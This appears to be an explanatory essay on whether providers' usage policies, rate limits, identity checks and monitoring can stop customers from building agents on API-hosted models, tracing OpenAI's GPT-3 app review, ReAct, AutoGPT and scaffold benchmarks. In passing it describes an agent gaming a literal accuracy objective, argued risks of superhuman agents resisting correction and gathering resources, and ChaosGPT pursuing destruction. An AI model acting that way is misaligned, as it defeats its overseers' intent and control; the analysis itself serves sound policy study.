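# Whether API usage policies can stop third parties from building agents on closed models

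## How an agent is built on a model reached through an API

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies sell access to their strongest AI models through APIs without handing over the models. A customer's software sends text to the company's servers, the model replies, and the customer pays by the amount of text. Many customers use APIs to build agents, which are systems in which a model chooses actions, ordinary software carries them out and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until a goal is met. The company hosting the model (the provider) sets terms of use, caps each account's usage, verifies some customers' identities and monitors traffic. Whether these measures can stop customers from building agents, or certain kinds of agents, depends a good deal on where the parts of an agent run.

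### Closed and open-weight models

A language model is a network of simple connected units, and a weight is a number that gives the strength of one connection. Training adjusts these numbers whenever the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anyone who has the finished weights and enough computer chips can run the model and change it. At release, a developer can either publish the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them and answer requests, which makes it a closed model. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, and users can get past the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026).

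Customers use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. Providers charge for both input and output, measured in tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.

OpenAI has released models both as downloadable weights and through an API. It released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, and published the full weights after it saw no significant misuse, as it recalled in a comment to a US government agency. It offered the much more capable GPT-3 through an API instead, and OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Sales would pay for research, and the models were so large that few firms could have run them anyway. The third reason, and the only one about control, was that OpenAI could respond to misuse by adjusting access to the API, whereas it could not control a model that people had already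 downloaded.

### The loop

A model behind an API takes in text and gives back text. (Many now accept images too, which changes nothing here.) "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers. To make an agent, the customer writes software that goes round the following cycle:

1. The software sends a request with the goal, the history of the work so far and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a set form for its inputs.
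2. The model returns a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in the inputs. One reply may hold several.
3. The customer's software carries out the action. It might query a database, write a file or run a program.
4. The software adds the tool call and its result to the history and sends everything back as the next request.

The cycle ends when the model returns an ordinary answer instead of a tool call, or when the software stops it. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same procedure for OpenAI's models. The core of the code is a single loop that tests one field of each reply. The special format for tool calls is convenient but not required, since software can also search a plain-text reply for the proposed action, as the open-source program AutoGPT did in 2023.

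Developers call the software around the model a scaffold or harness. It holds the loop, the tools, the memory and the standing instructions, or prompts.

### Three turns of an agent at work

Suppose a customer has a script, `train.py`, that trains a small model to recognise objects in photographs and prints the model's accuracy, the share of unseen test photographs it labels correctly. The customer wants an agent to raise that figure. The scaffold offers three tools, which read a file, edit a file and run a script. *ML-Agent* (2025) describes a similar set for agents that do machine-learning work. The accuracy figures below are invented.

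The opening request contains the goal and the list of tools. The model replies with two tool calls, one to read `train.py` and one to run it unchanged. The scaffold opens the file on the customer's disk, starts the script on the customer's graphics chip and waits a few minutes. It now has the text of the script and a starting accuracy of 84.0%.

Both go into the second request. This time the model returns an edit and a call to run the new version. The edit adds flipped and cropped copies of the training photographs, a common remedy when a model memorises its examples. The script crashes because the added code uses a library that the script never loads. The scaffold copies the last lines of the error message into the history, which requires no understanding of the fault.

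On the third turn, the model receives the error message and returns an edit that loads the library, along with another call to run the script. The resulting accuracy is 86.5%. The scaffold, which is set to restore the old version whenever accuracy falls, keeps the new one and sends the next request.

Real agents work much like this. The instructions printed in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a paper on medical models, tell an agent to edit the training script, run it and look for the score in the log. If there is no score, the run has crashed, and the agent should read the last fifty lines of the log and try to fix the problem. If the score is worse, the agent should undo its edit. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents improved three public training recipes, including one for classifying images, with no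 human intervention during the search for improvements.

The best-known example is *autoresearch* (2026) by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently. It is a small folder of code in which an agent edits one training file, trains a small language model for five minutes, keeps or discards the change, and starts again, about twelve times an hour. Over two days, Karpathy's own agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these sped up training of a somewhat larger model by 11%, according to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026). The setup instructions are to start "your Claude/Codex or whatever you want" in the folder, so the user chooses which company's model runs the agent.

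### What sits on whose machines

In the training-script example, the provider's servers only turned three requests into three replies. The script, the photographs, the chip that did the training, the tools, the loop and the record of what had happened were all on the customer's side. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division, in which the customer controls the agent's objectives, prompts, tools and surrounding machinery, and the provider sees only what crosses the API.

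In the basic arrangement the model keeps nothing between requests, so the scaffold must send the whole history every time, which adds to the cost. If the goal and tool list take *g* tokens and each turn adds *d* tokens to the history, request number *n* carries *g* + (*n* − 1)*d* tokens, and a task of *N* turns sends *Ng* + *dN*(*N* − 1)/2 in all. With *g* at 1,000, *d* at 2,000 and a hundred turns, the total is ten million tokens, though the history itself never grows much past 200,000. Scaffolds can shorten the history as they go, and providers offer ways to avoid processing the same text repeatedly, but a long-running agent still uses many tokens and is therefore more likely to reach a usage cap. That usage is also a good source of revenue for the provider, which is the same company that might want to restrain agents.

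Providers have begun to host more of the loop. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, where the model may search several times, up to a fixed number of rounds, before the customer gets a reply. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service in which the company supplies the loop and stores the history, and customers can also have the agent's commands run on Anthropic's machines. The provider can see and switch off much more when a customer uses this service. But the service is optional, and Anthropic also sells direct access to the model for customers who want to write their own loop. Anthropic says the vast majority of tool-use traffic involves tools that customers define and run themselves.

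### The four instruments

Developers of closed models usually filter content automatically, enforce their rules, and train their models to refuse some requests, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Training changes the model itself, whereas this report is about the terms on which customers can use it. Providers have four main tools for controlling that use.

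A usage policy sets contractual rules on what customers may do with a provider's models. Customers accept it when they open an account, and the provider can withdraw access from those who break it. When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, it prohibited uses such as harassment, spam and intentional deception.

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens an account may use in a given period, such as a minute or a day. Software that exceeds the cap gets an error message instead of a reply until the period ends. Providers use rate limits to share out scarce computing capacity and to contain abuse.

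Know-your-customer checks, whose name comes from banking, verify a customer's identity, and sometimes its location and ownership, before or during access. A light check might require a phone number, while a stricter one might require a passport or company records. The checks are meant to tie an account to a person or firm that the provider can refuse to serve.

Monitoring means examining requests and replies for signs that a customer is breaking the rules, mostly with automatic classifiers and sometimes with human reviewers. Without it, a usage policy restrains only customers who intend to follow it. Chocron and colleagues assume a log that records the input, output, time, session and account for every call. A provider that traces bad behaviour to an account can warn the customer, slow the account down, suspend it or close it.

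### Why anyone would want to stop agent-building

Most agents do routine, useful work, but some people want to stop others from building them, partly because they worry about fraud and hacking. The broader reason comes from arguments about catastrophic risk, many of which depend on AI systems that pursue goals.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent with more than human ability might resist correction even though nobody built it to. The first reason it gives is that nobody knows how to write down a goal that fully captures what was intended, and more capable systems will be better at finding the gap. The second is that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gathers resources. The paper proposes developing systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals, which it calls Scientist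 AI. It concedes that the likelihood of catastrophe is very hard to establish, and argues for precaution because the harm could be extreme and the odds are unknown. Readers who do not accept that step will find less reason here to discourage agents in general.

An agent can follow the wording of an instruction without doing what was intended, and the training script is a harmless example. An agent told to raise the printed accuracy could test the model on photographs used to train it, which would raise the figure without improving the model. Karpathy's design guards against this by putting the evaluation code in a separate file that the agent is told not to edit. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) sets out to test whether unattended coding agents pursue the intended objective or the literal one.

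A model offered through an API can become part of an agent even if it is not an agent itself. A scaffold can repeatedly prompt a system that only answers questions with "What should be done next?" and carry out its answers. A model can also help someone build a stronger system without being part of it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want Scientist AI to help researchers build smarter AI safely, but a less cautious customer could put similar help to a different use. Karpathy's experiment set off talk of AI that improves itself without limit, but Kahn explains that it fell short of that because the agent was tuning a different and much smaller model. Karpathy nonetheless expects every leading laboratory to apply the method to its own models.

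### Three aims

"Stopping third-party agents" can mean three things, and an instrument that serves one may be useless for another.

The most ambitious aim is to stop customers from building any agents at all. By this standard, the training-script agent is a failure of control regardless of who runs it or what the photographs show, and so is a program that files travel receipts. This aim fits the argument from catastrophic risk most closely, but it would also cover an enormous amount of routine activity. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in a sample of nearly a million tool calls by API customers, almost half were for software engineering and 0.8% were actions that appeared irreversible. A model estimated these figures from what passes through the API, so the second in particular is rough.

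A provider may instead want to deny agents to certain customers, such as a rival laboratory, a firm in a country it does not serve, or someone it has banned before. Under such a policy, a student is allowed to run the training-script agent and a barred laboratory is not, even if their requests are identical. Whether a use breaches the policy depends on who is behind the account, including anyone the account holder is fronting for.

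A policy may instead aim to stop anyone from building harmful agents. The builder's identity then matters less than the agent's purpose and effects, which are often the hardest things to infer from API traffic. The same edits to the same script could improve a model that sorts holiday pictures or one that picks out people for surveillance.

Under its original rules, OpenAI admitted only approved customers, cut off harmful uses, and assessed how open-ended each application was in a mandatory review before launch. Having a human in the loop counted in an application's favour. OpenAI could review every application because the API was then in private beta.

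## The case that API access lets a provider control what customers build

An agent built on a closed model needs the provider's servers for every decision, so the provider can stop it by refusing its requests or closing the account. Nobody can do that to an agent that runs on downloaded weights. The view that API access lets a provider control what customers build rests on this difference, and OpenAI's early review of applications was an attempt to exercise that control.

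### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, developed the idea into a general theory in *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane treats a trained model as both information and a tool. A company that publishes the weights gives away both, while one that hosts the model keeps the information and lets customers use the tool only in the ways it permits.

Shevlane thinks that publishing part of the information and holding back the dangerous part rarely works, because people who know enough to use a model for good purposes generally know enough to use it for bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft tried something similar with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried that its replies might be offensive, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could either get no text from it or find a substitute for the missing code online and use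 the model in full.

Nobody can recall published weights, which matters because the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are already irreversible. A provider that hosts its model can watch how people use it, then change the rules, limit what the model offers or withdraw it.

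Structured access works only if the provider prevents harmful use and stops users from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the model.

Shevlane calls the measures that serve the first condition use controls. Some are part of the software, such as training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, and others are procedural. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool. Hosting helps most with procedural controls, because the provider can check whether customers follow the rules and block those who don't.

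The second condition is needed because use controls don't work if users remove them, as they can by retraining an open-weight model. Customers of a hosted model don't have its weights, but they can still collect its answers and train a new model on them, which is called distillation. Shevlane suggests limiting the number of queries to make this harder.

A scaffold, however, neither modifies the model nor reproduces it. Even if a provider fully met the second condition by preventing theft, retraining and distillation, a customer could still run the model in a loop and give it tools. Controlling whether customers build agents therefore depends almost entirely on use controls, and in particular on the provider's ability to notice what a customer is building.

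Shevlane discusses a developer who builds a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions by placing a few examples before each user's message. In one example, the bot declines to name a presidential candidate because the question is not about mathematics. The developer sends this template through the API with every request, so the provider could "in theory" notice if the developer made the bot more open-ended than promised. The same reasoning applies to agents, perhaps more strongly, because their tool lists and histories also pass through the API. But it assumes that the provider inspects the requests and that the customer has promised something specific enough to check.

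One objection to API access is that it gives a great deal of power to companies with a commercial interest in selling it. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to minors. Shevlane also doubts that open release would spread power as widely as people assume, because users who download a model can do as they like with it but gain no say over how others use it. Governments did not set the rules for GPT-3, however, so OpenAI had to decide how much inconvenience to impose on paying customers.

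### OpenAI's application review

The GPT-3 API was Shevlane's main example and remains the closest thing to a test of the theory. By September 2020, three months after launch, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access (OpenAI, 2020). Approved customers could experiment, but they needed a second approval before offering an application to the public. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, Tingiris (2021) warned that going through the review was the only way to find out whether OpenAI would allow a given product.

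Reviewers asked how open-ended an application was, whether OpenAI supported the proposed use, how risky it was, who the users would be, and what the developer would do about misuse. OpenAI counted an application as open-ended if it let people easily generate large amounts of text from prompts of their own choosing. Developers could reduce concerns about open-endedness by restricting topics, capping the length of inputs and outputs, filtering content, limiting who could use the product, or having a person check the results.

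On the review form, OpenAI asked for a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing how the application handled several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI promised a reply, typically within two business days, but a contributor to its developer forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process* later recalled long delays.

OpenAI also published guidelines on what it was likely to approve, and they were particularly strict about chatbots. According to extracts in another forum thread, *Safety guidance*, OpenAI occasionally approved bots for social conversation if the developer could reliably keep them to a few named topics. Bots meant to act as friends had to meet a very high standard, and OpenAI did not allow flirtatious or sexual bots.

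Some of the rules were very specific. OpenAI sometimes approved summarising tools that accepted one paragraph, up to 150 tokens, and screened the output with a content filter. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked whether the limit applied to the user's whole text or to each API call, and concluded that OpenAI might approve a tool that split 600 tokens over four calls. If OpenAI did allow this, the limit would have done little to restrain programs that send many requests, as agents do.

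The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) records a February 2021 clarification that developers could not build tweet or Instagram post generators. The *Usage Guidelines* of AI21, which sold access to a competing model, prohibited software from posting generated text without human intervention in public places where more than 100 people might see it. Customers could build a bot for a seven-person team chat, but they could run a Twitter bot only if a human checked each tweet first. *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* quotes OpenAI documentation that classed a system as safety-critical if it was connected to machinery that could cause harm.

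A strict reviewer could have used these rules against most of today's agents. A general coding agent accepts almost any goal and may work for hours with nobody checking each step, so it would have done badly on both open-endedness and human oversight. However, the review took place before an application went live, so it might never have covered a program that a customer ran only for private use, such as the training-script agent in the previous section.

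### Project December and AI Dungeon

Jason Rohrer, a game designer, used GPT-3 to build Project December, a website where visitors could chat with ready-made characters or create their own. Its best-known character was Samantha, named after the AI in the film *Her*. One man made a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. An open-ended companion that any visitor could reshape was close to what OpenAI's guidelines most discouraged.

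In 2021, after Rohrer asked for more capacity, OpenAI told him to water down the project to prevent possible misuse or shut it down, according to Futurism. The conditions included installing a tool to monitor users' activity. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI withdrew his access. On 1 September he posted a screenshot of the company's email, calling it Samantha's "death sentence" and the staff unimaginative, NDTV reported.

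OpenAI used the control that a host has in theory, which no developer of an open-weight model could have done. But by then Project December had been open to the public for about a year. Rohrer had started it with a credential borrowed from a beta tester, so OpenAI's customer vetting had not covered him. He came to the company's attention when he requested capacity, and a smaller project might have gone on for longer.

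AI Dungeon, an online game, used GPT-3 to write stories with its players. In 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories involving children, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Newshub's *Man creates $5 AI bot to chat with dead fiancee* (2021). Reviewers could hardly have foreseen this from a short demonstration of the game, because it depended on what players later typed, and monitoring detected the stories only after the game had produced them.

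OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common. It had prepared for political disinformation but found, among other things, spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted it had been slower to act where it had no clear policy.

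OpenAI had also capped the length of outputs because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations, and the company came to suspect that short posts might be more dangerous. This is good evidence for Shevlane's point about learning from use, since OpenAI could find and correct its mistake while people were using the model. It is weaker evidence that the controls worked, because the number of people stopped is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many went unnoticed, which OpenAI did not give.

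### Why the review ended

OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform, and the API was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Three hundred applications in nine months is about eight a week, which a small team could review even if many others were submitted and refused. Reading one day's output, however, would take one person 34 years at 250 words a minute, day and night. Even at this early stage, people could review the design of each product, but only software could keep up with its use.

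OpenAI loosened the system in steps. In November 2021 it removed the waitlist, so anyone in a supported country could sign up and experiment. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to better safeguards, but the company still reviewed applications before launch. From 25 October 2022, developers could launch as soon as they had submitted their application, if they believed it complied. On 9 November OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications.

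OpenAI publicised the end of pre-launch review in March 2023, in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, and said better automated monitoring had made it possible. The same announcement introduced a model at a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. A spokesperson also justified the change in TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* by saying that the review had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps". TechCrunch added that OpenAI was under growing pressure to turn a profit, and that automation would let it take on more developers.

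The high approval rate is harder to interpret than OpenAI's explanation implies. The review may have been catching very little and not worth the delay, but the rate would also be high if the rules were deterring people. Developers had to confirm that they had read the guidelines before they applied, and many with unacceptable ideas presumably never applied. If so, removing the review would also remove some of the deterrence.

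Commercial growth probably did not make the review impossible. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025) reported that OpenAI is reviewing applications again, though only those that developers want to list inside ChatGPT. Developers complain in *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps* that even urgent fixes to approved products can wait for weeks. A large company can evidently review software if it is willing to frustrate developers. It has more reason to do so when products appear under its own name, and more leverage because developers need the listing to reach ChatGPT's users. An API customer doesn't need a listing to sell a product elsewhere or use it privately.

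The trial therefore suggests that a provider can keep whole categories of product off its platform if customers describe their products honestly and the provider accepts slower growth. OpenAI gave up the review because of the burden it imposed, and nothing in the record suggests that it had stopped working. There is much less evidence about customers who conceal what they are doing, and in the case of Project December, even an open breach lasted for some time.

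OpenAI's review of customers' applications provides almost no evidence about agents, because reviewers mostly judged chatbots, writing aids and search tools. OpenAI dropped the review before AutoGPT brought agents to wide attention in 2023, so nobody knows how many agents it would have rejected or how many builders would have applied.

### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defends access restrictions for models far more capable than GPT-3. It proposes limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and approved uses. The measures include know-your-customer checks, limits on fine-tuning (further training of the model on a customer's own data) and monitoring for unusual patterns of use. OpenAI already has a similar policy of supplying its specialised hacking models only to separately approved customers.

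The paper treats these restrictions as one of several safeguards, along with training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, and security against theft of the weights. Together, these should support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. If tests show that a model cannot help someone cause severe harm, the developer can base its case on that. Once the model can, the developer must show that its safeguards keep the risk tolerably low, and it should have a red team try to break them.

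DeepMind's approach is a good answer to the problem of scale because it would save the most demanding checks for a few dangerous capabilities, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had to consider every quiz generator and shopping assistant. However, its aim is narrower. It could keep a dangerous model away from unvetted customers, but it would leave most people free to build agents on models below the threshold.

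DeepMind's testing method assumes that outsiders will build scaffolds. The paper says developers should measure what a model can do after the kind of enhancement a motivated bad actor would attempt, since a model tested on its own may look safer than it is. It cites Glazunov and Brand (2024), who improved performance on a cybersecurity test by up to twenty times using techniques that needed no privileged access, such as letting the model use tools and reason step by step.

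## The case that any capable model a customer can call can be made into an agent

DeepMind's advice to test models inside the scaffolds that an attacker might build takes it for granted that customers can build them. A more pessimistic view of API controls starts from the same assumption and concludes that a provider cannot sell a useful model without also selling the main component of an agent. The argument has four steps:

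1. An agent consists of a model that follows instructions and software that acts on the model's text.
2. Any API worth paying for supplies such a model.
3. The customer writes the software and runs it on machines that the provider does not control.
4. An agent's requests resemble those that people send for ordinary reasons, so a provider that refused to serve agents would have to refuse a great deal of ordinary use.

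Agents and ordinary users can send a model nearly the same requests. A programmer who pastes in a script and an error message and asks for a correction sends more or less what an agent debugging a training script would send, and the reply is the same whether a person or a program then edits the file. A provider could make its API useless for agents by limiting replies to a sentence or training the model never to propose an action, but it would lose the programmer too. It might still notice that requests arrive faster than anyone could type them, or close the account of a customer it distrusts.

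### Agents without a tool-calling feature

Today's APIs have a special format for tool calls, which a provider could remove. Agents are older than the format, however.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described a method that needs only text. They wrote one to six worked examples by hand, each a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, and put them at the start of the prompt. The model continued the pattern. When it wrote `search[...]` with a name in the brackets, ordinary software fetched the first five sentences of the Wikipedia article, added them to the text as an observation, and had the model continue. Two other commands let the model find a phrase in the article and submit a final answer.

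In the paper's notation, the model chooses from *A* ∪ *L*, where *A* is the set of actions that affect the outside world and *L* is the set of all text the model could write. A thought comes from *L* and changes nothing outside, but it joins the record the model reads before its next choice, with no change to the model's weights.

The results were uneven. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, ReAct succeeded 34 percentage points more often than systems trained specially for the game. On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, it got 27.4% right, while the same model got 29.4% right by reasoning step by step without looking anything up. In a sample of failures, the researchers attributed 47% to bad reasoning, including getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% to searches that found nothing useful.

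*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces ReAct's success to examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, and reports that changes as trivial as swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. This is good reason to doubt that the model was doing much planning. It matters less to whether usage policies can stop customers from building agents, because a customer can write examples that resemble the agent's task.

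Most of the ReAct experiments used PaLM, which Google had not yet opened to customers. But Yao and colleagues also tried GPT-3, which OpenAI already sold through its API, and GPT-3 did better than PaLM.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Agents reached a wide audience in spring 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company in Edinburgh, put AutoGPT online on 30 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user gave the program a name, a role and up to five goals. AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to reply in a fixed format that included a command, such as searching the web or writing a file, and extracted the command from the reply. A separate database served as its memory.

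Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI at about the same time, hoping to automate the founding of a company. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that Nakajima was surprised when developers began running the code. The original version asked GPT-4 for a list of tasks, had it write a response to each, and used the responses to extend and reorder the list. It took no other action, but other developers soon connected it to the internet.

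People used these programs to look for sales leads, prepare podcasts and debug software. One user gave a copy of AutoGPT, called ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted rude tweets about people. The programs often repeated the same steps, which was expensive. GPT-4 cost at least three cents per thousand tokens of input, so a request that filled its 8,000-token window cost about 24 cents.

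Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, measured how well AutoGPT worked. They wrote 466 questions that are easy but tedious for people, such as finding the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial on a government website. They found AutoGPT slow and its results disappointing, and suspected that the way it called GPT-4 was partly to blame. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), a paper about a later agent, gives these percentages of correct answers on the GAIA questions:

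| System | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7 | 1.9 | 0 |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 15.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4 in FRIDAY, another agent | 40.9 | 20.1 | 6.1 |

AutoGPT was certainly an agent, but on most of these questions it was hardly more use than the bare model.

OpenAI does not appear to have acted against either program. Richards's company raised $12 million in October 2023, and Mialon and colleagues were running AutoGPT on GPT-4 when they published in November. OpenAI had stopped reviewing applications before AutoGPT appeared, and it earned money on every request.

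On 13 June 2023, OpenAI made agents easier to build by letting customers describe their tools to the model in a standard form (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). It had trained two models to recognise when a tool was needed and to reply in a format that software could read reliably. Willison (2023), a software developer, called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". OpenAI suggested that developers ask users to confirm actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, but did not require it.

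If providers withdrew tool calling now, agents would get worse but would still work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares tool calling with ReAct-style text on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet completed 11 with tool calling and 8 with text, Claude Haiku 10 and 7, and GPT-4o 10 and 6. Rerunning one of the tests unchanged moved the score by two tasks, so these figures are only a rough estimate of the loss.

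### Why tools tend to become agents

The theoretical argument predates all of these programs. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps. Both a tool and an agent work out which action would best serve some aim, but a tool shows the answer to a person, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers can decide which of the two to build. But when a company sells access to its model through an API, the customer is the programmer who makes that decision.

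Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people will usually choose agents over tool AIs, partly for economic reasons. If a person's checking takes up a fraction *h* of the time needed for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human can therefore at best double its speed. The human may also stop helping much. In chess matches where people chose among moves suggested by computers, they at first improved the play, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square.

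Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiments to run. It can also decline to act when acting would not help, so with enough experience to tell when that is, it should do at least as well as a tool.

The economic argument still holds. Karpathy's *autoresearch* runs experiments overnight, and few people would want to stay up to approve them. The argument about intelligence applies less well to API customers, because it mostly concerns systems that learn by acting, and a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights. Large language models acquired much of their ability by predicting text that people had already written. Arguably, the model in such an agent is a tool that does most of the thinking, and a thin layer of scaffolding makes it an agent. But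 the customer writes that layer, so this doesn't help a provider that wants to prevent agents.

Gwern's essay explains why customers will keep wanting agents, but it does not show that nobody can stop customers from building them. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure for them to continue.

The post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal wants a plan that makes good use of the available resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. For example, a customer who asks a current model how to automate a tedious job may well get back a script that calls the model in a loop.

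### Converting a system that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues consider whether Scientist AI, their proposed alternative to agents, could itself be made into an agent. They define an agent as something with intelligence, a means of acting, and goals, and Scientist AI would have only the intelligence. It would also keep no memory of earlier questions.

Someone could turn a question-answering system into an agent by feeding its own outputs, along with new observations, into the next question. An ordinary scaffold does this when it sends the history with every request.

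Scientist AI would give probabilities instead of instructions, but a customer could still easily build an agent on it, and the agent would be capable if the predictions were accurate. The customer's software would keep a history *H* and a list of possible actions. For each action *a*, it would query the model for the probability of reaching goal *G*, written P(*G* | *H*, *a*). It would then carry out the action with the highest probability, add the result to *H* and repeat the process.

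Bengio and colleagues propose several safeguards. Questions should not mention the AI, and if they must, they should describe an imaginary world in which its answers have no effect. The system should reject questions whose premises are contradictory or extremely improbable. A second copy of the system should check whether revealing an answer could cause harm.

The rules about wording would help an operator keep the system from acquiring goals of its own, but they would do little against customers, who write their own questions. The check for harm is more promising, since a provider could run it on its own servers, where customers couldn't remove it. But it would block dangerous answers and let harmless agents through, so it suits a provider that wants to stop harmful agents better than one that wants to stop all agents.

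Bengio and colleagues expect that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, and think that regulations and treaties can reduce this risk but not remove it. They also suggest that a Scientist AI converted into an agent, with its safeguards still attached, might be a good starting point for building safer agents.

### How much the scaffold adds

The main objection is that a loop contributes very little, and that a model becomes a good agent through training. AutoGPT and the original ReAct experiments seem to support this. Anyone could download AutoGPT's loop in 2023, and it still did not work well. Of the four prompting methods that Yao and colleagues compared, ReAct did worst on the two smaller versions of PaLM, but it did best after they trained those models on 3,000 successful examples.

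Early estimates of how much scaffolds and similar techniques could add were nevertheless high. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed tools, prompts, scaffolds and other ways people had improved finished models. They estimated that for most of the techniques, the developer would have needed more than five times as much computing power in training to get the same gain, and for some more than twenty times as much. They also warned that such improvements would be hard to govern because so many people could make them. Some of the techniques required further training, though, which an API customer can do only if the provider allows it.

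GPT-4's results on GAIA are consistent with this. The model alone answered 4% of the questions correctly overall, and with FRIDAY it answered 24%. Much of the gain probably came from being able to open files and web pages.

By 2025 the choice of model made more difference. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that, in the same scaffold, GPT-4.1 scored 49.7% on GAIA's public questions and Claude Opus 4, set to a high level of reasoning, scored 64.8%. GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in a second scaffold.

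METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested whether commercial scaffolds beat simple ones. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents with two of METR's general-purpose scaffolds. These are a plain ReAct loop and Triframe, which has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated one. The comparison uses the time horizon, the length of task a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

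METR estimated the uncertainty by resampling its results many times. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, though this difference was not statistically significant either. Claude Code and Codex may have been at some disadvantage, because their makers expect a person to check on the work and METR's tests ran without one.

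Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran a larger comparison and repeated many of the runs to see how much scores vary by chance. They put seven models in Claude Code, a similar product called OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. For the four models that attempted the larger group of tasks, average scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points. Switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome on 13% of the hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold.

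There were exceptions. With one Chinese model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit the length limit. With another, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Costs also varied, and for one model the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

Other recent results are consistent with this. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, solved 97.5% of 642 demanding programming tasks using mini-SWE-agent. The best result was 99.4%, from Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) covers 36 AI research tasks, which are closer to the work that raises concerns about AI self-improvement. Three leading models ranked in the same order in Claude Code, OpenCode and their makers' own scaffolds, though the scaffold somewhat affected how consistently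 the models performed.

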